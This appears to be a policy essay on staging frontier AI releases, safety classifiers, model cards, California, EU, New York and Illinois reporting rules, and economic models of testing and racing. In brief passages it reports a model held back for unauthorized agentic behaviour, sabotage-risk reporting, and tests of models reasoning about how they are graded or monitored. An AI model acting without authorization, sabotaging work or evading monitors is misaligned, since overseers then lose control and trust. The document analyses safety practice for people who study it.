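A paid tier reduces the number of users, and payment details may help the company identify an abuser. The price is hardly a barrier, though. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, according to UA.News' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. A thousand attempts to break its safeguards, at 2,000 output tokens each, would cost about $80 plus the cost of input tokens.

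### Mythos and Fable 5

Anthropic first gave the general public access to a Mythos-class model on June 9, 2026, 105 days after wide internal use began on February 24. During the first 42 days, its staff used Mythos Preview, and outside groups, including government organizations, tested it. Anthropic then announced access for a small group of cyber defense partners, 63 days before the public release.

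Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. Both defenders and attackers can use this ability, so Anthropic gave defenders a head start. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes a joint effort by AI developers, software companies, security researchers, open-source maintainers and governments to find and patch flaws before users of the next generation of models found them. Anthropic's safety policy did not require the restriction, so the decision depended on management's judgment.

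This kind of head start is temporary. Constantin reports that by October, about six months after Anthropic announced the partners' access, Anthropic considered the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly as good as Mythos at cyber exploits. Defenders therefore had limited time to find the flaws, write patches and get people to install them, and installation often takes the longest.

Amodei told a critic on X that Anthropic had waited until stronger cyber safeguards were in place and had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is plausible, but the 105 days don't measure how long the safeguards took, because Anthropic was also training Fable 5, a new model, during that time. The high cost of serving Mythos may also have contributed to the delay. The blogger thezvi says more generally that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite a near-term disadvantage, and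 that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are not obvious.

The small release also provided less evidence about the safeguards. Anthropic wrote that its bug bounty and its tracking of real threats would rely on models already generally available, because so few people could use Mythos Preview. The partner stage was good for finding flaws in other companies' software, but it gave people outside the partner group little chance to attack the model's safeguards.

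On June 9, Anthropic released one set of weights in two forms. Vetted partners got Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, and everyone else could use Fable 5. Anthropic kept its estimate of the risk from misaligned behavior at "very low", but general access created new routes to harm, such as a model undermining research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. A wider release can therefore require new analysis even if the weights stay the same.

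Anthropic changed one of Fable 5's safeguards within two days. The classifier for work on frontier AI had responded differently from the other classifiers, but from June 11 it handed requests to an Opus model, as the others did. A developer can make such quick corrections when it runs the model on its own servers, though in this case paying customers had received the first version.

In June, the US government then imposed a suspension that took Fable 5 offline for about 18 days. Anthropic had not chosen a rollback in response to its own monitoring. The government let selected companies and agencies regain access to Mythos 5 first, so the return was staged too. The episode shows that the public can lose access to a hosted model almost at once, which helps if the model is dangerous but is a serious problem for businesses that depend on it.

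### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber functions when it gave the first outside organizations access on September 3, 2026, four weeks after the first warning about the model.

Restricting a whole function is faster than perfecting a filter that blocks only its harmful uses. Security engineers and criminals may make almost the same request, and even an expert often can't tell which of them wrote it. A classifier is much easier to build if it only has to recognize advanced cyber work, whoever asks for it. Fable 5's classifiers work this way. However, honest security engineers also lose the function unless the developer vets them and gives them separate access, and vetting thousands of organizations takes staff.

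This approach suits dangers that come from users. It would not have been enough for the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back because of the model's own unauthorized behavior. An agent can overstep its instructions during ordinary office work, which would not trigger a cyber filter.

### The hold of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model, limiting its use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

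Some reports confused the release hold with the decision, in the same essay, to postpone pre-training of a later model. Johnson writes that the release delay gives researchers six more weeks, but those weeks come from the pre-training delay. Nolan's headline also describes a paused release. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, points out that postponing pre-training leaves the models already on sale available. Business Today correctly treats the two decisions separately. The release hold lasts until the classifiers meet a standard, so it will not necessarily end in January.

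The hold came three weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which its *Announcements* dates to November 9. UA.News reports that Fable 5.2 went to the public, while verified organizations could get Mythos 5.2 through special programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Scripps News notes that Anthropic had been updating both lines in recent months. The company apparently considered its classifiers good enough for the 5.2 models but not for what comes next.

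This is the repair loop at the level of a whole company. The model's weights may be ready before the classifier that has to protect them, and training the model further doesn't solve that. A developer can reduce the delay by using attacks on the current model to start building the next generation of classifiers before the next model exists. It can't finish those classifiers early, because nobody knows exactly what the new model can do until it has been trained.

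Outsiders have little information for checking whether the hold is justified, since Anthropic wrote the standard, tests the classifiers and will decide when they pass. The blogger thezvi raises a similar objection to safety testing in general: the major labs already do it, but it may have no "teeth". In this case the tests did stop a release, at least for now. If Anthropic published the required catch rate and false alarm rate, readers could judge whether the classifiers had improved or Anthropic had lowered the standard.

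### Weights that nobody can recall

All these options depend on the model running on servers that the developer controls. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, and people with a copy can ignore later fixes. They can also remove the model's refusals with a little more training.

In July 2025, days before OpenAI planned to release its two open-weight gpt-oss models, Altman postponed the launch indefinitely for additional safety tests and pointed out that nobody can pull weights back once they are out. OpenAI released the models on August 5, a little over three weeks later.

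An attacker could train away the model's refusals, so testing the finished model with them in place would have shown very little about the worst case. According to its model card, OpenAI instead used its own advanced training methods to fine-tune the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. Even this version did not reach "High", the level below Critical in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also found that an existing open model already scored about as well on most of the biological tests.

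This is the right kind of test for open weights, and few attackers in 2025 could have matched OpenAI's resources. But the result reflects what one team achieved with the methods available that summer. The weights stay available while fine-tuning methods and agent software improve, so the developer needs a wide margin below the danger level. A narrow margin is less serious for a hosted model, because the company can add a classifier after release.

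Staging can help a little even here. A company could first offer the model through its own servers, fix the problems users find, and publish the weights later. This would reveal ordinary faults and some attacks through prompts, but not what people can do by retraining the model, so the worst-case test still has to come before the weights are published.

### When staging can replace a test

Some tests are better done on a small group of users. The false alarm rate is better measured this way because no collection of invented requests fully resembles what customers ask. The same is true of speed, confusing answers and problems with unusual software. Each case does little harm, users notice quickly, and the developer can restore the old version. Another week of internal testing would probably teach the company less about these problems than three days with 1% of its customers.

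Help with biological weapons is at the other extreme. One success may be enough for a disaster, the attacker will keep quiet, and a rollback can't retrieve the information. A partner stage can't replace testing for this danger either, because vetted partners have no reason to seek such help. Emotional dependence is less dramatic, but it builds too slowly for a short stage to detect. A developer has to test for both dangers as well as it can before release and use the stages only as extra protection.

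Cyber ability lies between the two. Giving defenders access to Mythos Preview first was sensible, because the ability that made the model dangerous also let these partners repair flaws. But their experience could not show whether Fable 5's classifiers would stop criminals, so Anthropic needed separate attacks by red teamers to test that.

What users know also matters. A partner who has agreed to try an unfinished model can keep it away from important systems, but someone in distress who opens a chatbot hasn't agreed to test how it talks about suicide. Anthropic knew of the weaker results in this area when it released Fable 5 and published them in the system card, but few of the people affected will have read it. The changed system prompt may have been an adequate fix, but if it wasn't, those users were the first to find out.

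In the invented schedule, cutting the outside and internal safety tests to 5 days each brought the launch forward from day 42 to day 32. If only chosen partners get the model on day 32, the outside evaluators can spend their missing 15 days testing the repaired version while the internal tests finish, and everyone else can get the model on day 47 at the earliest. Partners then get it 10 days sooner than under the original schedule, and the public gets it 5 days later. If everyone gets the model on day 32, the company has skipped 25 days of testing, and customers will do some of that testing as they use the model.

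## Model cards, system cards and reports to regulators

Customers who will find some of a model's faults themselves should at least know what the developer has tested, and most can learn this only from the system card. In the invented schedule, the final documents took 4 days, or 1 day if drafting started early. A developer can avoid even that delay by publishing the card after launch, as Google and xAI both did in 2025, but California now forbids this for the largest models.

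### What a long card contains

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is about 247,000 characters long, or roughly 40,000 words, including the appendices added since launch. Most people would need about three hours to read it. OpenAI put the main safety findings on a separate page for readers with less time.

| Part of the Astra card | Contents | What staff can write before the final version exists |
|---|---|---|
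| Safety overview | Seven main findings | Almost nothing |
| Data and training | General description of both | Almost everything |
| Internal deployment | Controls on the company's own use of the model | Most of it |
| Model safety | Replies to harmful requests, protection of users under 18, images | Methods, but no scores |
| Robustness | Jailbreaks and prompt injection | Methods, but no scores |
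| Alignment | Unauthorized or deceptive behavior, and how well monitors catch it | Methods, but no scores or examples |
| Preparedness | Dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them | Definitions of the danger levels, but not the model's level |
| Appendices | Smaller models and later products | Depends on their own tests |

The training data description is the part of a card that staff can write earliest, and it is one of the least informative. OpenAI describes Astra's training data as diverse and filtered to reduce personal information, "like OpenAI's other models", so much of this text could go into the next card unchanged.

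Companies rarely explain who writes which part of a card. Presumably the teams that ran the tests draft the results, and an editor combines them. Outsiders also contribute, such as Gray Swan, a company that tests how well AI systems resist attacks, which worked with OpenAI on one of the prompt injection tests. The developer usually reviews summaries by outside evaluators, and each review can delay the whole card.

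Anthropic's cards are usually longer than OpenAI's. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi calls them "giant doorstops" and describes OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 as stingy by comparison. Even at about 150 pages, the card for Claude Opus 4.5 left out the results of several tests.

### Why the card comes last

The scores in a model card should describe the version that customers get. If a fix changes the weights after testing, the team has to replace the old scores and reread every sentence that interprets them. Changing a number takes a minute, but someone who understands the test has to check whether a claim such as "safer than its predecessor" is still true.

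OpenAI warns that the Astra card's scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the scores it published at launch. A developer that wants a fair comparison may therefore have to rerun the older models too.

Hurried final editing leads to mistakes, and the change logs at the front of the cards record some of them. The most serious is in Anthropic's November 2025 card for Opus 4.5. Anthropic wrote that it had trained only on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark, but the training data also drew on the public test puzzles. The card's chart showed scores on the public test set, so some of the puzzles were probably familiar to the model. On launch day, Anthropic corrected the statement and replaced the chart with scores on puzzles it had not trained on.

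Smaller corrections are common. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic changed one score from 70.7% to 70.6% and later corrected at least one more. Six days after launching Opus 4.8, Anthropic changed the description of one test from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". A model with an unlimited budget can do more work, so the change affects how readers should interpret the result.

These corrections are also evidence of care, since a company that never rechecks its card will have no corrections to publish. But software could prevent some of the mistakes by copying each score and its test settings directly from the evaluation records into the card. This would also save time, so the card's writers could spend their last day on the conclusions.

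### Shorter cards by comparison

A developer that has already assessed a more capable model can rely on that analysis for part of its argument about a new model's risks. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic argued that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new worrying alignment properties. Anthropic still ran tests before the launch.

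Anthropic also describes two products in one card when they share the same weights, as it did for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in its September 1 card. OpenAI added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card.

This is a sensible way to save time, as long as the comparison is sound. If the developer underestimated the danger of the first model, the second card repeats the mistake. A less capable model can also behave worse, so the argument works better for dangerous abilities than for habits such as flattery or unauthorized actions.

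### Launches with a late card or none

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and published its model card 22 days later, on April 16. Before the card came out, Google said that the release was "experimental", that it wanted feedback before a full launch, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. It also said it had already tested the model for safety. Critics called the published card sparse.

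The "experimental" label may have led customers to expect faults, but it did little to reduce the need for safety information, because the public could already use the model. If the tests were complete, as Google said, a basic card should have taken days to write, so publishing it three weeks later had more to do with Google's priorities than with writing time.

On April 14, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson said it was not a frontier model and would not get a separate card. This is a better argument than Google's, because a model that adds no dangerous abilities needs less new analysis. But readers needed at least a short comparison with earlier models to check the claim. Customers also needed to know about ordinary faults, which non-frontier models can also have.

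xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, and its model card is dated August 20, 42 days later. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said soon after the launch that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. But until the card appeared, outsiders had no results with which to judge those tests.

In the invented schedule, postponing all the documents would bring the launch forward by at most 4 days, which is little compared with the weeks the public waits.

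A shorter delay occurred in February 2026. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 with its system card on February 5, but published a separate Sabotage Risk Report, on whether the model might secretly undermine people's work, on February 10. Customers had most of the safety information from the start, but the late report covered the danger that Anthropic's ordinary tests were least able to rule out.

On the same day, Anthropic also changed one word of a commitment quoted in the card. The commitment had covered "all future models" that exceed Opus 4.5's capabilities, and Anthropic limited it to "frontier models", which it said matched the original promise in the Opus 4.5 card. As with GPT-4.1, the scope of the commitment depends largely on who decides what counts as a frontier model.

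### California's rule since January 2026

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it, rather than by the company's opinion. The threshold is more than $10^{26}$ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

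A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must give the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. A large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its own safety framework. A system card that contains all this information meets the requirement.

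SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, with an exception for access given mainly to develop or evaluate it. Outside testers can therefore work with a candidate before the report is ready, but the exception doesn't cover customers who try an "experimental" model. If the law had applied in 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had exceeded its computing threshold, their developers would have had to publish a report by launch day. Whether OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 was valid under the law would have depended on how much computation the model had used.

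Under this rule, a substantially modified model needs a new report, but the developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. A developer could plausibly treat an update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter users as too small to need a new report. The law also sets no minimum amount of testing, so an honest summary of a hurried test could meet the reporting duty, unless the developer promised more testing in its framework.

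Under SB 53, internal use doesn't count as deployment. A large developer has to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but the summaries are confidential. The law therefore didn't require Anthropic to publish a report during the six weeks it used Mythos Preview internally.

The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a compliant report, making a false statement about catastrophic risk, or not following its own framework. Only the Attorney General can bring the case. Smaller developers must also publish a report, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them. A false statement is not a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, which should protect most of the honest mistakes in the change logs.

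A company at the $500 million threshold takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. For a large developer, the risk to its reputation is probably a stronger reason to comply than the fine. Complying also adds almost no time, because the company publishes the report itself without waiting for state approval.

### The European Model Report

The EU's Code of Practice calls for a much more detailed document for models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones. Developers who sign the safety chapter agree to send a Model Report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, by the time they place a model on the market. European Commission (2025) gives the full requirements.

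The developer must explain why the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that justification. It must also explain how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. For each relevant test, it includes the results, the elicitation methods and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Random selection is useful because a developer that picks its own examples can easily choose flattering ones. The report also describes the access and resources that internal and outside testers received, so the AI Office could compare, for example, a three-day test with the code's example of 20 business days.

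A developer may deliver the report up to 15 business days (three weeks) late, but only if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer sends an interim report without delay. The interim report contains the reasons for proceeding and any developments that materially change the risks, while the detailed test results can follow. This is a reasonable compromise on paperwork because the developer must still have its reasons ready at launch, although the AI Office may have to judge them without the detailed results for up to three weeks.

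The public waited 16 business days for Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card and 30 for Grok 4's. The Gemini card would have narrowly missed the European limit, although that limit applies to a different document.

Report updates also have deadlines. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines its earlier justification, it must finish a new risk assessment and update the report before the changed model reaches the market. It must then send the update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. For its most capable models, it normally has to provide an updated report at least every six months. The research center CSET says developers must carry out the whole risk process at every major deployment decision.

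Signatories give the AI Office the report without redactions, except those that national security laws require. They need to publish a summary only if it is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, and the code sets no date for it. They don't need to publish one for a model that is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. A company could therefore meet its European obligations on time and still leave customers without a card for weeks. But if the model exceeds California's threshold and launches there on the same day, a public report is due anyway.

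The code also has a transparency chapter on more ordinary technical documentation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories complete a form before the model goes on the market and keep it for at least 10 years. Companies that build products on the model should normally receive the information they need within 14 days.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act applies to developers whether or not they sign. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, far more than California's fine.

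### New York and Illinois from 2027

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. As in California, developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (Public.Law, 2026) they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

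*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, as published by Public.Law, caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the original bill had allowed $10 million and $30 million.

New York also requires a disclosure statement about the company. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. The developer renews the statement only every two years or after certain changes, so this requirement should rarely delay a launch. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026).

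Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. The law firm Crowell, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, describes a transparency report very similar to California's, and a system card can again serve as that report. The law also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which the law firm Latham & Watkins calls the first such requirement in the US. The audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit checks whether the company complies with its obligations over the year, so it doesn't have to delay any single launch.

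| Rule | In force | When the launch document is due | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | By deployment, in public | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Code published July 2025 | By market release, to the AI Office, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
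| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | By deployment, in public | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 | By deployment, in public | $3 million per violation |

The Illinois penalty comes from Carahsoft's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a summary by a company that sells technology to governments.

One well-prepared system card can satisfy all three states because the reports they require overlap so much. The rules may still change. Skadden notes that the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws on AI developers, and IAPP describes a White House order to challenge such laws in court. California's law also does not apply where federal law overrides it. The Illinois bill, by contrast, had support from both parties and passed the House 110 to 0, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315*.

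### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first widely reported complaint under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had launched it without the safeguards that its own framework required at that level. A developer that breaks its published framework violates SB 53 even if it publishes its transparency report on time.

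According to AllMind's *OpenAI appears to have violated California’s AI safety law*, OpenAI contends that the safeguards weren't needed because it reads the framework as requiring them only for a model that could also act on its own over long periods. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before releasing the model (Fortune, 2026). Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

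The Attorney General's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. No fine or court case over the complaint seems to have become public, so the allegation remains unproven.

The Midas Project has the better argument on timing. A company that finds an ambiguity in its own safety rules just before a launch will be tempted to choose the reading that lets the launch go ahead. SB 53 does little to prevent this, because it gives a developer that materially changes its framework 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons. On a plain reading, the developer could change a rule, launch the model and explain the change afterwards.

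The Midas Project could complain within days because OpenAI had published both its framework and the model's risk level. A developer that had made vaguer promises would have been harder to accuse. If regulators punish only broken promises, companies may promise less, which is a good reason for the law to set some minimum requirements.

### Whether writing the card changes the decision

Public evidence suggests that cards mostly record decisions already made. Apollo Research's warning about Claude Opus 4 and the decline in performance on self-harm conversations in the August 2026 update of GPT-5.6 both came from tests, and the companies reported them in the cards after deciding what to do.

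OpenAI added some of the Astra card's caveats after the launch. On September 9, six days after the first customers got access, it expanded the discussion of what the alignment tests could not establish. It also removed a comparison chart to reduce confusion and rewrote the section on models that reason about how someone will grade or monitor them. The new text distinguishes thinking about this from acting on it in a way that undermines the test. These changes improved the card, but they came too late to influence the decision to launch.

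A card can also describe a weak process behind a correct decision. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi thought Anthropic was right to release that model but that its way of reaching such decisions was "breaking down" and might fail for Opus 5. A reader who checks only whether the release decision was sensible would miss this problem.

These documents could have more influence on the release decision if staff started writing them earlier. Before the results arrive, staff could draft the argument for release with blanks for the scores and state which results would defeat it. If a score then crossed one of those limits, they would have to change the conclusion or explain in writing why they moved the limit. This would not delay the release, because staff can do it while the tests run. The European requirement to name the conditions under which a justification fails encourages the same practice.

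### What a late card takes from outsiders

When a card is available at launch, people can act on it almost immediately. The day after Astra's release, eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that the model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. A company could consider that before giving Astra access to its own systems. Grok 4 customers had to make such decisions for six weeks without xAI's test results.

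Publishing a document late also delays independent review of it. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report came out 30 days after the report's first version. If a report comes out 42 days after launch and a careful review takes another 30, the public gets an independent opinion on day 72. By then, many customers will have moved on to a newer model.

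## What a delay costs, and when ending tests pays

No amount of testing finds every fault, and each day of testing costs the developer money. At some point, another day costs more than it saves. Software engineers worked out a formula for that point more than forty years ago. The formula only partly fits AI models, but it shows which numbers an argument about a launch date depends on.

### A formula for when to stop

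Goel and Okumoto published their model of software testing in 1979. By day $T$, testers have found this many faults:

$$m(T) = a\,(1 - e^{-bT})$$

Here $a$ is the number of faults at the start and $b$ is the rate at which testers find the remaining ones. Testers find many faults in the first weeks and fewer later, because fewer are left.

A year later, the two became the first to work out the cheapest release date, according to Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*. A simple version assumes that users eventually run into every fault the testers missed:

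$$C(T) = c_1\,m(T) + c_2\,\big(a - m(T)\big) + c\,T$$

A repair costs $c_1$ before release and $c_2$ after it, and each day of waiting costs $c$. The difference $k = c_2 - c_1$ is what the company saves by finding a fault in time. On day $T$, testers find about $abe^{-bT}$ faults and save $k$ on each. Testing stops paying when that daily saving has fallen to $c$:

$$T^* = \frac{1}{b}\ln\frac{abk}{c}, \qquad \text{faults left} = \frac{c}{bk}$$

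Suppose a candidate has 40 faults and $b$ is 0.05 a day. These numbers, like all those in the table, are invented.

| Case | Extra cost of a fault after release | Cost of a day's wait | Best time to stop | Faults left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $5 million | $1 million | Day 46 | 4 |
| Competition doubles the cost of waiting | $5 million | $2 million | Day 32 | 8 |
| Developer also bears $15 million of public harm per fault | $20 million | $1 million | Day 74 | 1 |
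| Testers find faults twice as fast | $5 million | $1 million | Day 30 | 2 |

Doubling the competitive pressure doubles the number of faults at launch. Compared with doubling the pressure, faster testing brings the release forward slightly more and leaves only a quarter as many faults.

If testing ends at the best time, the number of faults left doesn't depend on the number at the start. A worse candidate, with 80 faults, should stay in testing for 60 days and would then also have 4 left. If the leadership has already fixed the launch for day 46, the candidate will still have 8 faults, so a fixed date does the most damage when the candidate is poor.

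The company also loses very little by stopping slightly early. In the starting case, ending the tests a week too soon costs it about $1.4 million overall. If each fault does $15 million of harm, losing that week of testing costs the public about $25 million. A manager may be right that cutting the week made hardly any difference to the company, but it could still be a bad decision.

### Where AI models don't fit

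The formula assumes that a team repairs each fault as soon as it appears and that the repair works. Later versions allow for repairs that fail or create new errors (Kumar, Anand and colleagues, 2015, *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective*). If one repair in five creates a new fault, the best stopping time in the starting case moves from day 46 to day 58. The share of repairs that create new faults could be higher for AI models, since another round of post-training can change behavior that nobody meant to change.

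The team also can't count an AI model's remaining faults, because the set of faults can change. A new jailbreak, or a new tool for the model to use, can turn harmless behavior into a dangerous fault months after launch.

A bigger problem is that the formula treats all faults alike. Suppose that the model also has one flaw that would cause $10 billion of harm, and that testers find it at a tenth of the usual rate. By day 46 they have found 90% of the ordinary faults, but there is still a 79% chance that they have missed this one. If the developer bore the full harm, the formula would tell it to keep looking for

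$$\frac{1}{0.005}\ln\frac{1 \times 0.005 \times 10{,}000}{1} \approx 782 \text{ days}$$

No company will test a model for two years. For a danger like this, it makes more sense to withhold the risky function or build a safeguard that works even if nobody finds the flaw.

Even for ordinary software, the team has to estimate $a$ and $b$ while testing continues. Nagaraju and Fiondella tried this on a published record of 397 faults, updating their estimates as the failures came in. The formula first indicated release after 30,500 units of testing time, but the cheapest time to release turned out to be 79,397. Releasing at 30,500 would have cost 21% more than the minimum. Waiting until 51,000 would have reduced the excess to 0.3%.

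The calculation used one data set and assumed that testing had found every fault by the end. Still, the paper's advice to wait until the formula has recommended release several times in a row seems sensible for AI too, because a week of red teaming that finds nothing may mean only that the testers have run out of ideas.

### When rivals set the price of waiting

The formula takes the daily cost of waiting as given, but in a race that cost depends on what rivals do. A company that releases early raises the cost for the others.

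Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled $n$ teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is enmity. When $e$ is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

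If nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $se$ more to it than losing. But it would have won anyway in $1/n$ of cases, and in those it now runs an extra risk of $\varepsilon$. The gain and the loss balance when

$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

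with a maximum of 1. If everyone knows all the capabilities, the leading team's safety is its lead over the next team divided by $e$, so a leader with a close rival takes few precautions. The table applies the model's formulas with $\mu = 1$.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster, capabilities unknown | Risk of disaster, capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
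| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Although these figures aren't forecasts, they show that the risk rises with more teams, more hostility between them, and more knowledge of how close the others are. AI developers know a good deal about each other because they publish benchmark scores at every launch. But the finding about knowledge depends on even a tiny lead being enough to win. If luck decides close races, publishing capabilities may lower the risk, because teams that learn they are far apart have less reason to hurry.

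*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more competitors mean more danger. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) In the paper's model, dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good.

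Several replies dispute that racing is a company's or country's best choice, as it would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too, and that its benefits may be smaller than they look. In the model of *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster would prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stopped. But they can't observe each other well, so each keeps going in the hope that the others will give up first.

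Amodei replies that competition can also improve safety. In his November essay, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in that practice. He concedes that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real", and that a leading company speeds up the whole field. His evidence is his own experience, and he has an obvious stake in the argument.

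There is a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people repeatedly choose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The rules resemble those of the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which a developer that skips safety procedures gains speed but runs a growing risk of a setback. The maximum risk in the experiment was 10%, 60% or 90%.

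People chose unsafe development about as often at 60% as at 90%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. They mostly reacted to each other, and the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker, because race position was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not another. Both findings came from exploratory analyses after the planned hypotheses had failed. The players also risked only their own winnings, while an AI company puts other people at risk.

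Most of this theory fits an ordinary launch poorly. A company that releases a chatbot two weeks after its rival can still sell it, and can compete again with its next model. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, enmity is low, so the case for skimping on safety is weak. The case gets stronger if executives believe that a small lead now will decide who builds much more powerful AI later.

### What delay has cost so far

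According to Epoch AI, the median lead on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, has lasted about seven weeks. Releasing the model in the invented schedule 10 days earlier would add about a fifth to a lead of that length. But leading the index doesn't necessarily bring a commercial advantage, because many customers won't switch models for a few points.

Anthropic chose to postpone pre-training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company wants to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. No incident caused the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said that they are rarely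 more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

Six weeks is nearly as long as the median lead, but a late start doesn't have to delay the release by as much. Researchers can use the time to improve the training recipe, and the processors can do other work. The actual loss will become clearer only when the model comes out. Customers did have to wait for Mythos. Constantin reported in October that Amodei estimated Anthropic had given up a good part of a several-month lead, but the estimate included no dollar figure.

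Anthropic's revenue gives at least a rough scale. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts it at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the quarter before. That is about $183 million a day, but a late launch doesn't stop sales of existing models. If all of the growth had come from new models, and every launch had happened one day later, the quarter's revenue would have been lower by

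$$\$16.8\text{ billion} \times \left(1 - 1.45^{-1/92}\right) \approx \$68\text{ million}$$

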